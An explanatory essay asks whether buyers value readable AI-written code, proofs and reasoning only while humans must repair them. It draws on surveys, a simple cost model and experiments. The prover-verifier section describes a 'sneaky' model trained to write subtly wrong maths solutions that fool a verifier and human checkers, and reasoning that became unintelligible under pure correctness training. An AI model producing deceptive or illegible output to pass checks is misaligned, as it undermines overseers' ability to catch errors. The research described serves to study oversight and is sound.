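# Do markets reward readable AI output only while people must still repair it?

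## What the claim says and where it comes from

Software developers now hand a large part of their work to coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that a colleague normally reviews before it is accepted. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reported that the ride-hailing company Uber, in a technical note of August 2026, attributed more than 70% of its change requests to agents. Because such requests vary widely in size, the share of code written by agents may differ from that figure.

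People who review or buy AI-written code generally want to be able to read it. One explanation is that they still have to repair it and build on it. If that is the only reason, demand for readable code should fade as AI systems stop needing human help, and the same should hold for AI-written proofs and designs.

### An application that is almost finished

The need for repair is easy to see in vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term, used it for programming in which people describe what they want and "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Bizcommunity's *Woohoo I Vibe Coded my own app*). This often works for the first 90% of an application, but the last bugs are hard both for the person, who has never read the code, and for the model, which has to work with the tangled files it produced. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted a complaint from a vibe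 coder who had reached this point. The user wrote that once something breaks, the code is "just dead weight" and a developer has to be paid to look at it.

Sağlam's *How to fix a vibe-coded app that's stuck* describes an expense tracker built with an AI tool and left on the code-sharing site GitHub. It would not open. The build tool could not find one of its packages, an automatic check for mismatched data types failed in several files, and the code contained three charting libraries, one of them abandoned halfway. A card comparing this month's spending with last month's showed a 100% rise when there was nothing to compare. A developer could have fixed any one of these problems quickly. They pile up because a model works from the files it reads and the description it gets, so when a fix fails, the next prompt usually adds code on top of the failed attempt.

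Sağlam got the tracker running with about 17 minutes of agent time and one small change by hand. The example comes from Draftbit, a company that sells app-building tools, so it is partly advertising, but it is some evidence against the claim that nobody can rescue such code. Sağlam's advice is to go back to the last working version, write down exactly what one failing feature does wrong, and ask the agent to explain the code before changing anything. Someone who has never looked at the code may find even that difficult. For worse cases, Draftbit sells two to six weeks of a human expert's time, partly to restructure the code so that a person can maintain it.

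Those customers are buying legible output. An output is a finished product of an AI system, such as code, a proof, a design or a report, and it is legible if a competent person can understand, check and change it at reasonable cost. Repair means any human work on the product after delivery, including work that extends it. The human intervention rate is the share of AI outputs that need repair during their useful life.

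The argument about demand concerns the legibility of the program itself, which is mainly what the buyer gets. Legible output is different from readable reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can be easy to follow even when the final code is a mess. Legible output is also different from an explanation of a model's internals, the numbers and computations that interpretability researchers study. Even a perfect explanation of those would not show the owner of the expense tracker which line produces the wrong percentage.

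### Panickssery's question and the replies

Nina Panickssery, who writes about AI safety, started from the nearly finished application in a 2025 post, *On optimizing for intelligibility to humans*, and attributed the mess to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well, so developers need a way to score the attempts. They can use tests or ratings of which answer people prefer. It is much harder to build a training environment in which the model has to guide a person through a task, or write code that someone else finds easy to build on, because the score would depend on how a human reader fares afterwards, and human readers are slow and expensive.

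In *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code*, Loukides and Henney (2021) had already used sorting to illustrate the measurement problem. A unit test, which checks the results of a small piece of code, doesn't show whether a function sorts a list by a good standard method or by an absurd one that tries out permutations. They guessed that the qualities people can measure would improve and the others would get worse, much as dogs bred for one trait end up with bad hips.

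Panickssery asks more generally whether the easiest way for an AI to solve a problem will often be one that people find especially hard to understand or work with. She anticipates the answer that this is a passing phase, which ends when AI systems are reliably better than people at the task. She disagrees, because she thinks at least some people should still be able to verify what AI systems produce and step in when necessary. That is an argument about what people ought to preserve. In a separate note, she also forecasts that people will come to see that they need human experts for oversight, auditing and accountability, and will pay for them. This forecast needs more support than she gives it, because something can be valuable to everyone without any particular buyer wanting to pay for it.

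One reader replied with a scenario that makes the forecast look optimistic. If AI progress stopped now, automatically generated software would soon be everywhere, and people who write libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) would feel less pressure to keep them readable, because AI systems could read them anyway. There would be no financial reason to hire a person to work out what the code does if it cost less to run the AI a thousand times and hope for one success. Another reader doubted that the pressure would work this way, arguing that current agents are bad at noticing new libraries and judging whether they suit a task, so a library's author would mostly want models to mistake it for the newest version of something familiar.

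The scenario matters because the human intervention rate can fall even though the code has as many bugs as before. Agents still fail often, but people find it cheaper to retry than to pay an engineer.

### The view that readable code is a leftover

Panickssery's opponents argue that AI systems write tidy functions with sensible names only because they learned from human code, and that the habit will not last. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but after training on millions of games against themselves, they played moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. The opponents expect code to change in the same way as developers train models for results instead of resemblance to human work. People would then study a program from the outside, roughly as physicists study nature, and would look inside only with great effort. They would rely on trusted AI tools to establish that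 the program was correct, fast and safe. The economic part of the argument is that effort spent on comments and readability for human maintainers is wasted, because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later.

The idea is several years old. Loukides and Henney compared AI-written code to compiler output, the machine instructions translated from a programmer's code, which almost nobody reads any more. They thought readability would matter as long as people helped with debugging. They expected "a rapid phase change" once people could trust a code model's output. Welsh (2023) went further in *Large language models and the end of programming*. He argued against the goal itself, telling his audience that computer science had always aimed for programs that humans implement, maintain and understand, and that humans are terrible at all three.

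The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. A game of chess has a winner, which gives self-play a complete score to train on, but few pieces of ordinary software have a specification that complete. Loukides and Henney made their forecast conditional on people being able to state a program's behaviour precisely enough to be confident in the result. The vibe coder with the broken application already has an AI author that can always come back, and the application is still broken. Better models may solve both problems. But Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, points out in *Codeless future illusion* (2026) that the makers of diagramming tools also promised in the 1990s and 2000s that code would disappear, and finds that codebases do not appear to be going away.

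Mark Seemann, a programmer who has written a book on fitting code to the limits of the human mind, is less sure either way. In *Does code quality still matter* (2026), he grants that long methods and obscure names are faults only because human memory and attention are limited. Duplicated code, for example, causes trouble because a person cannot find every copy, but a machine perhaps can. Still, some program structures may take an AI more time or more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) to change, in which case bad structure would remain expensive even if no human read the code. Seemann worries that people could not help with such a problem because it would be too foreign to human ways of thinking.

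### Why people pay for legibility now

Debugging is the most visible reason. VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) reports that 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer than expected. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

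People also value readable code because they want to extend it, and that reason can outlast the need to debug. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, wrote in 2026 that he now considers reading AI-written code mostly pointless. He expects the newest models to find far more errors in his latest change to Redis than his own review will. He still reviews the code, "out of respect for users", because many programmers will modify it by hand. If he were free to choose, he would instead have a model write a design document describing each data structure in ordinary language, so that a programmer could learn the ideas and then direct an agent. Extending code counts as repair here, so his example fits the claim quite well, since his reason for reviewing would disappear if Redis users stopped editing by hand.

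Responsibility for AI output can require people to read it even when it needs no repair. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent may not sign off a contribution to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements and take full responsibility for it. These requirements apply even if the code has no bugs.

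Surveys suggest that many developers feel something similar. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools* reports that 61% want to understand their code fully before they implement it. Libnanews reports that in the 2026 edition, almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. These answers are hard to interpret because the respondents were volunteers, and a person who wants to understand code may just be afraid of having to debug it later.

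An older reason for making code readable has little to do with any of this. Nguyen quotes the line "Programs must be written for people to read" from a classic computer-science textbook, and Beck, in *Is Source Code Going Away?*, likewise treats code as a medium for communication and understanding. It is unclear how many buyers would pay for code that serves this purpose. Nguyen thinks that what people write for one another has already moved from code to prompts and specifications, which is close to what antirez wants from his design document.

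### Three versions of the claim

People who link readability to repair seldom say how strong they think the link is. The weakest version of the claim is that repair is one of several reasons people want readable output. It implies only that as humans intervene less often, people will give up somewhat less computation, time or performance to make output legible. Evidence against it would have to show that they don't give up any less. For example, repair would not be even part of the reason if teams that fix their agents' code by hand every week sacrificed the same amount to keep it readable as teams that do similar work but almost never fix code by hand.

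A stronger version of the claim is that buyers want readable AI output mainly because people must repair it, so most of the demand for readability would disappear once repair was no longer needed. It would count against this version if many buyers still spent most of what they used to spend on readability, even though their AI output hardly ever needed human work.

In the strongest version of the claim, markets reward readable AI output only because people must repair it. Loukides and Henney come close to this view when they tie readability to the debugging loop, as does anyone who expects readable code to disappear once AI systems maintain it. One well-documented group of buyers who never repair anything but knowingly pay extra for readable output would refute this version.

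Readable output is evidence of market demand for readability only if buyers pay extra for it so that people can read it. AI-written code doesn't meet that condition if it is readable because the model learned from human code, at no additional cost, or if a company keeps it tidy because its agents work faster on it. Unreadable code is ambiguous evidence too. Willison (2025) describes proving with tests that a model's convoluted code works, and then having the model rewrite it until it looks good to him. Someone who can do that at any time may leave the code ugly for now and still value the option of reading it.

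JetBrains's surveys offer a first, rather weak test of the claim. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026), the share of developers unwilling to leave debugging to AI fell from 76% to 54% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the share who would leave code review entirely to AI rose only from 33% to 43%. If people read code only to repair it, one might expect the two shares to change by more similar amounts. But the surveys measure opinions rather than purchases, and reviewers also look for bugs.

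Better evidence has to separate repair from responsibility, which go together in the familiar cases. The programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison (2025) quotes, recommends vibe coding for prototypes and throwaway projects because, he argues, code is a burden only if somebody has to maintain it. Hardly anyone would pay to make a throwaway prototype readable, as all three versions predict, but almost nobody is responsible for one either. In the Linux kernel, people both fix the code and sign for it. The informative cases are those where AI output almost never needs repair but somebody is still accountable for what it does.

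## An economic model of when readability pays

The small model below shows how demand for readable output would change as repair becomes rare, and how that result changes when costs other than repair are included. Its dollar figures are invented for illustration. The model starts by assuming the strongest version of the claim, that buyers pay for readability only because it makes human repair cheaper, so it cannot be evidence that the claim is true.

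### Paying now for cheaper repairs later

Suppose a company orders software from an AI system and can choose how legible it should be. The letter l stands for the level of legibility. At l = 0 the company gets whatever readability comes free. Every further unit of l has a legibility cost of k dollars in extra computation, time or lost performance. The software will need repair with probability p, the human intervention rate. That repair costs H dollars if l = 0 and H/(1 + l) dollars otherwise, so one unit of legibility halves the bill and four units reduce it to a fifth. The company picks l to minimise its expected cost:

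cost = k·l + pH/(1 + l)

A little more legibility raises the first term at the rate k and lowers the second at the rate pH/(1 + l)². The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which means that (1 + l)² = pH/k. The best level of legibility is therefore

l* = √(pH/k) − 1

If pH is no larger than k, even the first small increase in legibility costs at least as much as it saves, so the company buys none. The results below use H = $10,000 and k = $100.

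| Human intervention rate (p) | Expected repair cost at l = 0 | Best level (l*) | Spending on legibility | Expected repair cost at l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 | $400 | $500 |
| 4% | $400 | 1 | $100 | $200 |
| 1% | $100 | 0 | $0 | $100 |
| 0.5% | $50 | 0 | $0 | $50 |

The company stops paying for legibility when p falls to k/H, which is 1% here. At that point, one program in a hundred still needs a $10,000 repair, and whoever does it has to work with code that nobody paid to make readable.

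This result does not depend much on the exact formula. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same formula for how checking effort uncovers AI errors, because it is easy to solve. If each unit of legibility instead cut the repair bill by a constant proportion, to H·e^(−l), the company would buy 3.2 units at p = 25% and 1.4 at p = 4%, and would still buy none at p = 1%.

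The result depends more on whether some kinds of legibility are very cheap. If a one-page description of the program costs $1 to generate and halves the cost of any repair, the company should buy it unless p is below 0.02%. The design document that antirez would like to have might be nearly this cheap and useful. If so, buyers could give up readable code but keep buying the document for a long time.

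*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people generally overestimate k. Rudin found that when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to result, usually predict about as well as opaque ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. If k were $10 instead of $100, the company in the example would buy about two units of legibility at p = 1% and would keep buying some until p fell to 0.1%. But Rudin's evidence comes from prediction on tables of data, and large programs may be different.

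In the formula, the company also has to choose l in advance. Suppose an AI system could rewrite the code legibly after it broke, at the same price per unit. The company would then pay for legibility only when it needed a repair, and its expected cost would be p × (k·l + H/(1 + l)). The best level would be nine units whatever p was, and at p = 1% the expected cost would be $19 instead of $100. Companies would want legibility for as long as they had to make repairs, but none would pay for it in the finished product. However, the rewrite would have to behave exactly like the original, and an AI that couldn't fix the program may not understand it well enough to do that.

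Postponing the expense is especially attractive if the software may never matter. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) models start-ups that take shortcuts in their code. According to the paper, once code is cheap to write, the hard question about a shortcut is whether its cost comes due only if the product succeeds. Illegible code in a prototype looks like a shortcut whose cost is conditional in this way.

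### The cost of checking

People also read AI output to find out whether it needs repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a worker who receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability q and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. Longer checks find more errors, with diminishing returns. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes R minutes, while an error that slips through causes a loss of c minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

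This model has the same structure as the model of repair, although Lijo built it for a different purpose. Below the threshold, errors still occur and the worker is right to let them pass. Above it, a more accurate AI does not reduce the number of errors that get through, because the worker responds by checking less. Faster checking does reduce that number. If legible output halved the time needed to find an error, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and people would keep checking output they would otherwise accept unread.

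Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that compared short AI-written briefs with the company filings they drew on. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything, near the break-even point set by the costs in its prompt. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a single AI model with its costs spelled out, so the experiment is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that buyers who overrate an AI's reliability would stop paying for readability too early.

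A buyer also can't easily tell whether p has fallen far enough. To be 95% confident that the human intervention rate is at most 1%, the buyer would need 299 outputs in a row that needed no repair, by the same calculation that Lijo uses for error rates. A new model or a new kind of task would restart the count. For agent-written code in general, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) says it is still unclear how much human intervention is needed after delivery.

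In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat the cost of checking as the main constraint on a whole economy. They argue that computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while human time and experience limit how cheaply anyone can verify the results. In their model, verifying a task costs w·t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was good, and S is the expert's experience. The time t can range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for a bad investment. Each task also has a verification budget B, the most anyone will pay to check it. If automation is cheap and verification costs more than B, companies have an incentive to use the AI's work unchecked.

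Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become one of the most valuable things a company can sell, but that would not necessarily create a market for readable output. They point out that a buyer can often check a result, such as a predicted protein structure, without understanding how the AI reached it. They also expect sellers to compete by insuring outcomes, and buyers to pay for tamper-proof records of which system did what. A company with good insurance might never ask for readable code. The paper is a theoretical argument that only sketches insurance and liability, so it is better evidence about incentives than about what companies will do.

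### When machines maintain the code

The company in the example buys no legibility at p = 1%, but it would buy some if coding agents did most of the upkeep and worked more easily with legible code. Suppose that agents will use $300 of computation to update and extend the software over its life at l = 0, and that this cost falls with legibility in the same way as the cost of human repair. The numerator in the formula then rises from $100 to $400, and the best level of legibility rises from zero to one. If people never had to repair anything, the $300 alone would still justify about 0.7 units of legibility.

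Upkeep could easily be larger than this. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore works through an example in which each month of writing code leads to ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. At that rate, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after two and a half years. The team then adopts an agent that doubles its output. If each piece of code takes as long to maintain as before, the team's productivity is back where it started after 19 months. If each piece takes twice as long, that happens after about five months. The team would keep the gain only if the agent also halved the time needed to maintain each piece of code. Shore's figures are rough guesses, as he admits, but they show why a company might care about maintainability even if its customers never look at the code.

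The calculation assumes that one l serves both people and machines. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) offers some support for this. It studied 465 pull requests written by agents and found that a quality score designed around human maintainers also tracks how many tokens agents use in review. But this association doesn't mean that every feature that helps people also helps machines. Clear variable names, for example, may help a person much more than an agent that can trace each variable through the whole program.

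If the two kinds of legibility are separate and each costs $100 a unit, the company buys about 0.7 units of the kind that helps machines and none of the kind that helps people. So the extra $300 makes code more readable for people only to the extent that the two kinds overlap. Shore also mentions that AI could make maintenance more productive without making the code easier to maintain. In the model, that would reduce the $300 and give the company less reason to buy either kind.

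### When experts become scarce

Suppose instead that the people who can repair AI output become more expensive, so H rises from $10,000 to $40,000. With p at 1%, the expected repair bill is again $400, and the company buys one unit of legibility.

There are reasons to expect expert wages to rise somewhat. If the human intervention rate falls from 4% to 1% while companies order four times as much software, the number of repairs stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the supply of human judgment for review does not grow just because agents can produce more patches. Catalini and colleagues add that experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, so if agents take over that work, fewer people will become experts unless companies or governments pay for other practice. But wages would have to rise a lot to matter, because in the model a fourfold increase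 in H only just offsets a fall in p from 4% to 1%.

Catalini and colleagues nevertheless draw nearly the opposite conclusion from scarcity. If experts' wages rise faster than their speed at checking, verification gets more expensive, and companies use the AI's work unchecked for more tasks. They call this "verification cost disease". The two conclusions differ because the company in the simple model cannot avoid a repair. If it can replace the broken program instead, it compares the cost of legibility with the cost of replacement. At H = $40,000 and p = 1%, paying for legibility gives an expected cost of $300 at best. Replacing the program whenever it fails has a lower expected cost if a replacement costs less than $30,000.

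Scarce experts therefore strengthen the demand for readability mainly where a company can't replace its existing software, such as a payroll system with ten years of records and special cases. A marketing website is usually replaceable, so if engineers were expensive, its owner would probably generate a new one.

### Harm to people outside the sale

So far the company has counted only its own costs, but its software might also leak strangers' personal data or wrongly deny someone a loan. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, so neither counts it.

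Suppose the expected harm to third parties is $800 at l = 0 and falls with legibility at the same rate as the repair bill. At p = 1%, the expected repair bill and harm at l = 0 total $900, and the best level of legibility for everyone together is √9 − 1 = 2. The company still picks zero, because two units of legibility would raise its own expected cost from $100 to about $233. They would also lower the expected harm to others from $800 to about $267, so society would be $400 better off even after counting the company's loss of about $133.

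Catalini and colleagues reach the same result for verification. In their model, each company bears only a fraction of the harm that its unchecked AI systems cause, and the smaller the fraction, the less it checks. A company that bears none of the harm makes no effort to verify. Companies also don't capture the benefit when others use the tools and knowledge their verification produces. In the example here, a company that had to bear 37.5% of the $800 would buy one unit of legibility, and one that had to bear all of it would buy two. Liability rules are one way to shift the harm onto the company.

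The assumption that legibility reduces harm holds only if somebody reads the code. A company that almost never needs repairs has little reason to look, so the reader might have to be an outside auditor, a security researcher or the lawyer of the person who was denied the loan. If no such reader exists, or the company keeps the code secret from them, the two units cost $200 and prevent almost no harm. The argument for paying for legibility on behalf of third parties is therefore also an argument for giving someone access to the code and a reason to read it.

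Similar conflicts can arise inside an organisation. Huang and colleagues model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In their main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Because the worker has less to lose, some workers rationally delegate the task and check so little that the employer is worse off than without the AI. A small difference in checking ability also leads to a sudden switch from careful checking to none. An employer may therefore pay for readable output that its staff will not check.

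### Sellers who gain from dependence

A seller may have reasons to deliver something hard to read, particularly if it also sells the repairs. This matters in the version with $300 of machine upkeep, where the buyer wants one unit of legibility, but not in the basic example at p = 1%, where the buyer wants none.

That unit lowers the bill for upkeep and repair from $400 to $200, so the buyer would pay up to $200 extra for it. Suppose the seller does all the upkeep and repair, and 60% of what it charges for that work is profit. Supplying the legible version costs it $100 to produce and $120 in lost profit, so it would want at least $220 extra, and there is no deal. If only 30% were profit, it would accept $160, and both sides would gain. The seller's interest in repairs therefore blocks legibility only when its profit on them is high (in this example, more than half of what it charges). If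 the buyer can't tell before the purchase how legible the product will be, the seller gets no extra money for legibility and has no reason to supply it, whatever its profit on repairs.

High profits of this kind last only if customers find it hard to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies older economic research on switching costs to AI. In that research, sellers compete hard for new customers, then raise prices once those customers can't easily leave. The paper adds that these customers also have less power to make a seller reduce harm.

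Researchers disagree about how hard it is for customers to switch AI suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that moving work to open models, which anyone can download and run, would be worth around $25 billion a year worldwide. It takes this as a sign that users pay extra for reliability and integration, and to avoid the trouble of switching. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns that an organisation can tailor its workflows, tests and stored knowledge to one AI model until it can hardly produce software without that model. By contrast, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies that write their own software with AI depend less on suppliers than those that buy packaged software, because several providers offer similar models and the code is portable. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect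 agents to make it cheaper to move data between suppliers, except where a mistake would be very costly, as with tax filings.

Portable code is much less useful if the next supplier can't understand it. Shore notes that a team which stops using its coding agent loses the extra speed but must still pay to maintain the extra code. The team can easily switch sellers if another company's agents work with that code just as well, but if only the original agent can, the code's illegibility is itself a switching cost. The evidence on lock-in concerns tools and workflows more than the code itself, and it doesn't show that any seller makes code hard to read on purpose.

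COMPAS, which predates the current generation of AI, is a better-documented case of a seller profiting from an opaque product. It is a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and it uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reported that a model with three rules was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It is free, and Rudin saw no obvious way for a company to make money from it.

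COMPAS's documentation suggests that it too would be interpretable if its owner published it. Making it legible would therefore have cost almost nothing in the ordinary sense, yet the buyers still got an opaque product. Rudin argues that secrecy protected the seller's income, while the harm from a mistaken score fell on the prisoner who served too long because of it. This case differs from the repair example because the seller was protecting a product that others could have copied, and a few cases can't show how common the problem is. But it shows that a market can fail to supply legibility even when it costs almost nothing.

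One of Rudin's remedies was to make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Buyers would then know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model. That might be enough to persuade a buyer who is harmed by the model's errors. But when a court buys a risk score, defendants bear the consequences of its errors, so the court could read the comparison and still choose the opaque tool.

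## Experiments on what readability costs and what it is worth to people

AI developers have since compared language models they trained only for performance with ones they also trained to be readable, which measures the kind of loss that Rudin wanted sellers to disclose. Other researchers have studied the value of readability by asking people to extend or review AI-written code. In the economic model, the training experiments are evidence about k, the cost of legibility, and the code studies are evidence about H, the cost of a repair.

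These experiments measured what readers need or prefer. No participant bought anything or had to choose between a cheaper product and a more readable one, so the results can show whether buyers would have a reason to pay for readability, but not whether they do pay.

### A game between a strong model and a weak one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy rose a great deal, but the solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

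The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking is most useful.

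To keep the solutions legible, the researchers set up a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In both roles it gets a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

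In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier until its sneaky solutions score as well as its helpful ones. The researchers then reset both models and add the new solutions to the verifier's examples for the next round, so a trick that fooled the verifier once is less likely to work again.

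In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer for the father's age is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gets Shawna's age right but gives five times nine as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, then does the arithmetic correctly and gets 75. To catch the second error, the verifier has to compare each line with the wording of the problem. This is easier when the solution takes one small step at a time, so the helpful prover has an incentive to write that way.

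The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors, while the helpful prover became more accurate. In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later training rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct.

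However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models at about 60% and 80% accuracy, so training for legibility gave up about 20 percentage points.

The evidence on how well people can detect deliberate errors is weaker. Contractors labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The main test also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because a prover had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions for them.

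The method is also sensitive to the difference in size between the two models. With a verifier ten times smaller than the usual one, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

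### Whether the lost accuracy is worth it

A buyer who wants correct answers should accept a less accurate model only if its readers catch enough additional errors. Suppose readers misjudge 20% of solutions from the model trained only for correctness and 10% of solutions from the legible model, and are equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect solutions. These error rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reported. The last row assumes a model could be legible without losing accuracy.

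| Model | Correct solutions | Readers' error rate | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correctness | 80% | 20% | 64% | 4% |
| Trained with the game | 60% | 10% | 54% | 4% |
| Legible at no loss of accuracy | 80% | 10% | 72% | 2% |

Readers accept as many incorrect solutions from the model trained with the game as from the one trained only for correctness. They miss half as large a share of its errors, but it makes twice as many. They also accept fewer correct solutions from it. Its solutions take less time to check, but a buyer who cared only about the answers would probably choose the model trained only for correctness. Legibility isn't worth this loss of accuracy as a way to catch errors, but it would be if the loss were close to zero.

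Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when trained to write readably, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and an explanation for the reader. They suggested that a second model could make the reasoning readable. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller open models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator has to keep the solver's answer. It loses reward if it argues convincingly for a wrong answer, because otherwise it could learn to make the solver's mistakes harder to spot.

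On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. They point out that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. A more serious limitation is that they ran no test with human readers. They found that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but this doesn't show that people would catch more errors in them.

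If the result holds for human readers, making solutions legible would require some extra computation but would not reduce accuracy, and buyers could postpone that computation until somebody needed to read a solution. Translating software is harder than translating solutions to maths problems, where only one number has to stay the same, and a small verifier might fail to detect that a translated program behaved differently.

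### DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek accepted a trade-off for readability in a model it released publicly in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, trained with rewards for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. R1-Zero became very good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

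For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the target was English and 90 of 100 words were English, the model received 0.9 on top of its reward for correctness. DeepSeek also started R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style.

To test how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text. The effect on performance may have been different for R1, which is almost a hundred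 times as large. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 maths competition, against 77.9% for R1-Zero, so readability was at least compatible with strong performance. But R1 also had other training that R1-Zero lacked.

A reward that counts words can't distinguish clear reasoning from muddled reasoning in the same language, so this experiment measured only the loss from a modest improvement in readability. Later work suggests that the loss also depends on the reader's language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling a model's reasoning language reduces its accuracy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models usually did better with Swahili or Telugu reasoning after researchers translated it into English. A Swahili speaker who wants to follow a model's reasoning may therefore have to give up more accuracy than an English speaker.

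DeepSeek's decision is weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because DeepSeek gave up some performance to make its model's reasoning readable even though users don't normally repair that reasoning. But the loss was slight, and DeepSeek made the choice for its users. Users may also have wanted readable reasoning because it helped them find mistakes in the answer, and they might not care whether the final code is readable.

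### Developers who extend AI-written code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether code written with AI help is harder for the next developer to work with. They ran their experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others worked without one. The researchers then gave the resulting programs at random to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

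The new participants took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. The researchers found no significant differences and estimated that any benefit from AI was small at most and highly uncertain. They measured quality mainly with CodeHealth, the score designed around human maintainers. In the original task, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with an AI assistant, although Borg and colleagues treat this part of the experiment as observational. The AI assistants seem to have saved time without making the next developer's work noticeably harder.

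A buyer relying on this experiment would have no reason to pay extra for code written without AI. But the experiment doesn't show that readability is worthless, because the two sets of programs may have been equally readable. To measure what readability is worth, researchers would have to give some developers a deliberately less readable version of the same program and see how much longer the work took. The experiment also predates the widespread use of coding agents. The assistants of 2024 completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, so a person still put the program together and could tidy the code along the way.

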